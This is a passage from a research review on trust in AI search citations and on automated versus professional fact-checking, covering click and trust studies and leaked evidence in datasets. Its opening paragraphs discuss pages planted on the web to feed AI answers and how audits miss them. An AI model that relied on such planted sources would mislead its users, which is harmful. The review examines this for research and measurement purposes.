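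The audits count statements that the cited pages don't support and sites with bad ratings. Neither count would include a planted page that supports its claim and sits on an unrated site. A sample can also miss rare cases. If one answer in 1,000 relied on a planted page, researchers who could recognise such answers would still find none in a sample of 600 55% of the time. Among two billion users, the same rate would affect a great many people.

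Researchers could measure how often planted pages succeed by publishing many harmless false pages on subjects with different amounts of existing coverage and reporting every result, including failures. They would then have to take the pages down, though someone might already have cited them.

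## How readers and professional fact-checkers treat sources

A product that checks only whether sources support a claim leaves readers to judge the sources. Readers can use the links to open each page, see who wrote it and decide whether to believe it. Researchers have studied how often people do this, and how links affect their trust when they don't.

### Who opens the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, uses the browsing records of 900 US adults who had installed a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. Users clicked a link in the summary on 1% of their visits to results pages with a summary.

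Pew's figure of 1% is probably a little low. Pew reran the searches in April instead of capturing the pages users saw, and it recorded only the first three sources in each summary, so it would have missed a click on the fourth. But even if the true rate were three times as high, users would have opened a cited page on only 3% of visits.

Users also clicked ordinary results less often when a summary appeared (8% of visits, compared with 15% when none did). The summaries may not have caused all of this difference, because they appear more often for questions, and someone with a question may need only a short answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which gives the same figures, warns that observational data can't establish the cause. A field experiment with 1,000 users provides better evidence of the cause. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*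 (2026) reports that in this experiment, Agarwal and Sen found that the summaries substantially reduced clicks on ordinary results.

People describe themselves as more careful than the Pew figures suggest. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI chatbots at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verify answers, and 14 said they always do. The rest said they verify some of the time, and reviewing the chatbot's sources was among their most common methods. The two results are compatible, since a person who checks one answer in 50 also verifies some of the time.

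People asked to judge an answer don't necessarily consult its sources either. In Ouyang and Narechania's (2026) *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 12 students evaluated the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, with hover and click rates of about 22% and 12%. Most satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for a firm conclusion, but the finding is consistent with the other results.

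### What a citation does to trust

A link can make people trust an answer even if they never open it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. The researchers found the links by searching Google for the text of the finished answer. Some participants instead saw random links from searches for other people's questions.

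Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, though they trusted random links less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked citations on 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), where checking meant only moving the mouse over a number to see the web address. When they checked random links, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 average for answers without citations.

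People who checked a citation generally trusted the answer less. The experiment can't show whether checking made them doubtful or doubt made them check.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment in which 4,927 people read text from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. People trusted the text more and were more willing to share it when it had reference links. Trust and willingness to share were no different when the links were broken or invented instead of valid. In Ding and colleagues' study, random links lost some trust, perhaps because they often pointed to an obviously different subject, whereas an invented address can look relevant.

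Warren and colleagues tested how well people can judge an answer by looking at it. They showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong. One recommended watering the plant every day, another multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and a third gave a starting dose five times too high.

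Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63, on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers with icons for their sources scored 3.79, which was not significantly different from the other designs. Answers marked as high confidence scored 3.77, and those marked as low confidence scored 3.62. The chatbot's stated confidence therefore affected people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was right. Participants saw only screenshots and could not open the sources, so the experiment measures only first impressions. But people seldom click on sources anyway, so they often judge answers on first impressions alone.

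In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Warren and colleagues, people who verified the sources became better at telling when to rely on an answer, although they still sometimes relied on wrong ones. The material people are given to check also matters. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares people who judged AI-extracted data using the full source, retrieved passages or a language model's explanation. Those given explanations worked quickly but were less likely to notice errors. This is worrying because, in Verma's test of legal citations, most of GPT-5's explanations for accepting a wrong page described content that was not on it.

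Even a reader who opens the page and finds the right sentence has only confirmed support. Professional fact-checkers do something different.

### How professionals refute false claims

In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) studied 100 false or mostly false claims investigated by PolitiFact or Snopes, both American fact-checking sites. (NLP, natural language processing, is the field that builds software for handling text.) They set aside 25 claims that depended on material such as images or scam websites. They read the articles on the other 75 and recorded the main way the fact-checkers refuted each claim.

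| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's own basis did not bear it out | 35 | 46.7% |
| Found direct counter-evidence | 20 | 26.7% |
| Showed that the claim's source was not credible | 14 | 18.7% |
| Found no trusted evidence for it | 5 | 6.7% |
| Relied entirely on an expert's statement | 1 | 1.3% |

Fact-checkers could directly refute the claim that President Obama's policies had caused rolling blackouts in many parts of the country by showing that the blackouts had natural causes. For other claims, they had to examine the source. The claim that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts was based on tax legislation that didn't support it, and the claim that a terrorist in Barcelona was Obama's cousin came from a satirical article.

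The shares are rough because fact-checkers often combine several methods and the researchers had to choose the main one. The sample is also small and comes from two American sites. But the pattern is a problem for most automated checkers, because they look for documents that contradict a claim, and only about a quarter of these refutations worked that way.

### Sharks and vaccines

PolitiFact rated false a claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines could cost the lives of 500,000 sharks. If the claim were true, credible outlets would probably have reported it, and a search would find their reports. If it were false, they would have little reason to publish an article saying that vaccine production won't harm sharks.

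The fact-checkers therefore asked why anyone believed the claim. The reasoning behind it went roughly like this:

1. Squalene, an oily substance, comes from sharks.
2. COVID-19 vaccines contain squalene.
3. So making enough vaccine for everyone will kill a great many sharks.

The second step was false, so the claim lost its basis.

Suppose a program searches for the words of the claim and, with luck, finds a list of the vaccine's ingredients that doesn't include squalene. The list doesn't mention sharks, so a typical reader would conclude nothing about them, and the correct label is "not enough info". The list is evidence against the claim only for someone who knows that the claim depends on squalene, which neither the claim nor the list states.

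Glockner and colleagues use the term "source guarantee" for the missing assurance that a document is, or is about, the thing the claimant relied on. The fact-checkers needed one for 49 of the 75 claims. Searching by wording can't provide it, because a program could identify the ingredients as relevant only if it already had the information that the shark claim rests on a mistake about squalene. The alternatives are to find direct counter-evidence, which often doesn't exist, or to look at the claim's context, such as the post it appeared in and anything the post linked to.

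The same difficulty arises when someone misdescribes an event. A post claimed that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures, but the protest was about gas extraction. An accurate report on the gas protest doesn't contradict the post unless both concern the same protest, and comparing the texts can't establish whether they do.

The fact-checkers' verdict of "false" is reasonable, even though refuting the reasons for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Vaccine production might kill sharks in some way that has nothing to do with squalene. But the fact-checkers traced the claim to a mistake about ingredients, so its popularity is no longer evidence for it, since people would have repeated it whether or not it was true. There are also no credible reports of half a million dead sharks, which somebody would probably have noticed. For a less conspicuous event, a lack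 of reports would be much weaker evidence, and "unproven" might be a better verdict.

### Test sets that contained the answer

Researchers could overlook this problem because their test sets often included evidence from published fact-checks. Glockner and colleagues examined MultiFC, a large collection of real claims from 26 fact-checking organisations. Its builders had searched Google for each claim after the fact-checkers had checked it. For a claim that Google Earth had found a woman stranded on a desert island, the evidence included the words "The Truth: The story is a hoax" from another fact-checking site.

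Glockner and colleagues call such evidence "leaked" because it would not exist for a new claim. They searched for it automatically, using the web addresses of fact-checking sites and words such as "hoax", and found it for 69.7% of the 16,244 false or misleading claims. They then read the evidence for 100 claims where the search had found none, and 32 of those had leaked evidence too. Allowing for a few false alarms, these results suggest that about 77% of the claims had leaked evidence.

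The researchers tested whether programs took advantage of this by training a language model to predict PolitiFact's rating from the evidence, without showing it the claim. Accurate prediction should have been nearly impossible.

| What the model saw | Correct ratings, leaked evidence | Correct ratings, no leak found |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 59.2% | 23.0% |
| Claim and evidence | 59.3% | 25.9% |

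With leaked evidence, including the claim made almost no difference. Without leaked evidence, the model given only evidence did about as well as always answering "half true" (22%). For PolitiFact claims that had both kinds of evidence, using the leaked kind roughly doubled almost every score, so the gap doesn't come from one group of claims being easier.

Other datasets had the same problem as MultiFC. Glockner and colleagues reviewed 16 datasets. Six avoided the problem by using artificial or reworded claims, for which counter-evidence is sure to exist. The other ten used real false claims, but the evidence in each dataset was leaked, insufficient to reach the verdict, or both.

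### How far later work meets the criticism

AVeriTeC, the dataset with a label for cherry-picking, deals with part of the problem by using only evidence that predates the claim, which excludes any fact-check written in response. But its annotators had the professional fact-check to guide them, so a journalist had often already worked out what the claim rested on. Programs in the AVeriTeC competition don't have that help, which may be one reason the task is hard for them.

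The newer *From Articles to Premises* (Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses published fact-checks. The researchers collected 13,106 PolitiFact articles and extracted 49,718 links to sources the journalists cited. A language model rewrote the sentences containing these links to make sense on their own. The researchers removed sentences that state the verdict, partly in response to Glockner and colleagues. Using the rewritten evidence improved scores for predicting verdicts by 10 to 20 points.

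Even with the verdict removed, an article still reflects the journalist's work in finding relevant evidence. If an article on the shark claim mentions squalene, it does so because a fact-checker discovered that squalene mattered. This is fine for Sahitaj and colleagues' purpose of reusing evidence when an old claim comes back in new words, but it doesn't show that a program could handle a new claim.

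Programs that search the live web have the same advantage with old claims, because they can find the fact-check. This helps users but makes old claims a poor test. The earlier audit of four chatbots used such claims, so its results may partly reflect the fact-checkers' work. An AI agent with web access could in principle trace a new claim to its origin by opening the post, following its link and reading the legislation, but the agents in *DRNOISE* often retrieved the true records and still repeated the false review. A fairer test would give agents claims that no fact-checker had yet examined, save their answers, and compare them with the verdicts published later.

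### What fact-checkers want from a source

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents about how they work. Retrieving evidence was the core of the job, and the crucial part was finding primary sources, such as court documents, official statements, original footage or the person who first made the claim. A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation". Automated checkers, by contrast, mostly rely on secondary sources such as Wikipedia and news reports.

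After finding a primary source, fact-checkers assess its reliability. A Polish fact-checker described checking a report's methodology, whether it covered the right period, and whether anyone had criticised it or modified the data. Fact-checkers also compare sources with one another, while automated tools usually judge each document separately. If the documents don't settle the question, fact-checkers ask someone. For example, a Ukrainian journalist asked environmental experts whether a figure was realistic.

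This routine still includes checking whether sources support a claim. An American journalist said that if an AI tool gave her sources, she would use the material only after clicking on each one to "make sure it says what the AI says it says". Colleagues and editors then check the work again, and at one organisation the whole team has to agree before publishing an article.

These are ten people's accounts of their own work, and several had trouble explaining how they reach a verdict, with one citing "instinct". But a much longer study, in which Lucas Graves observed American fact-checking organisations at work, suggests something similar. According to *SoK*, a review of formal methods for fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), one of his main findings was that fact-checkers establish truth by reconciling a claim with a web of accepted sources, rather than by comparing it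 directly with the world.

To some extent, all checking ends in more records, but programs and fact-checkers use those records differently. A program that finds one supporting page has no evidence against that page, but a fact-checker who finds that an official figure conflicts with two others has to explain the conflict before using any of them. Comparing sources can still fail if the accepted sources share a mistake, as the histories of the Haymarket bombing apparently did.

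### Steps without a test of correctness

Kekatos and colleagues describe the professional routine as nine stages: monitor public debate, select a claim, match it with earlier checks, construct a checkable version, gather evidence, adjudicate, justify the verdict, correct it if necessary, and intervene against the spread of false claims. They then reviewed 121 works, including research papers, standards and regulations, to see which stages have a precise definition of success. Four did not:

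| Stage | What it involves | What has no stated criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Recognising a claim that someone has already checked | When two differently worded claims mean the same thing |
| Construct | Turning a remark into a claim that evidence can settle | Whether the new version is faithful to the remark and has a definite scope |
| Justify | Explaining the verdict | Whether the explanation follows from the evidence |
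| Correct | Changing a published verdict | How new evidence should change it |

Programs routinely match claims and write justifications, but without a standard for when the result is correct. The other two stages are largely missing from automated systems. (Kekatos and colleagues found works by following citations, so they may have missed some.)

The verdict on a claim can depend on how the fact-checker interprets it. To check whether "unemployment is falling", a fact-checker has to choose a period and a version of the statistics. PolitiFact had to choose a starting point when it checked Trump's claim about manufacturing jobs. A program that chose a different starting point could compare the claim with the data without error and still reach a different verdict.

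Kekatos and colleagues propose a formal test for justification, in which the evidence actually used must entail the published explanation. The test would catch explanations that describe content missing from the page. But it is still a test of support, though a stricter one, so an explanation that follows from a false document would pass. Ratings of publishers don't solve this problem by themselves. Kekatos and colleagues call such a rating "a bare verdict moved up one level, from the claim to the source", because readers can't see which past judgements produced it. A written background check is better in this respect, since readers can examine its reasons.

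Professional fact-checkers lack a formal standard, and they partly make up for this by committing to a procedure. The International Fact-Checking Network certifies fact-checking organisations, and four of the five commitments in its code concern how they work. One is to give sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. Readers who did so could discover a bad or missing source, though the studies of clicks suggest that few will try.

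Gathering evidence is not among the four stages in the table, but Kekatos and colleagues list it as an open problem. Citing Glockner and colleagues, they argue that a guarantee about the verdict is empty if counter-evidence is systematically missing. Nobody can guarantee a complete search of the web, so they suggest guaranteeing only that a system considered every relevant document in a named collection up to a stated date. Software could monitor whether the system did so. For the shark claim, the software would also need a definition of "relevant" that covers an ingredient list that doesn't mention sharks.
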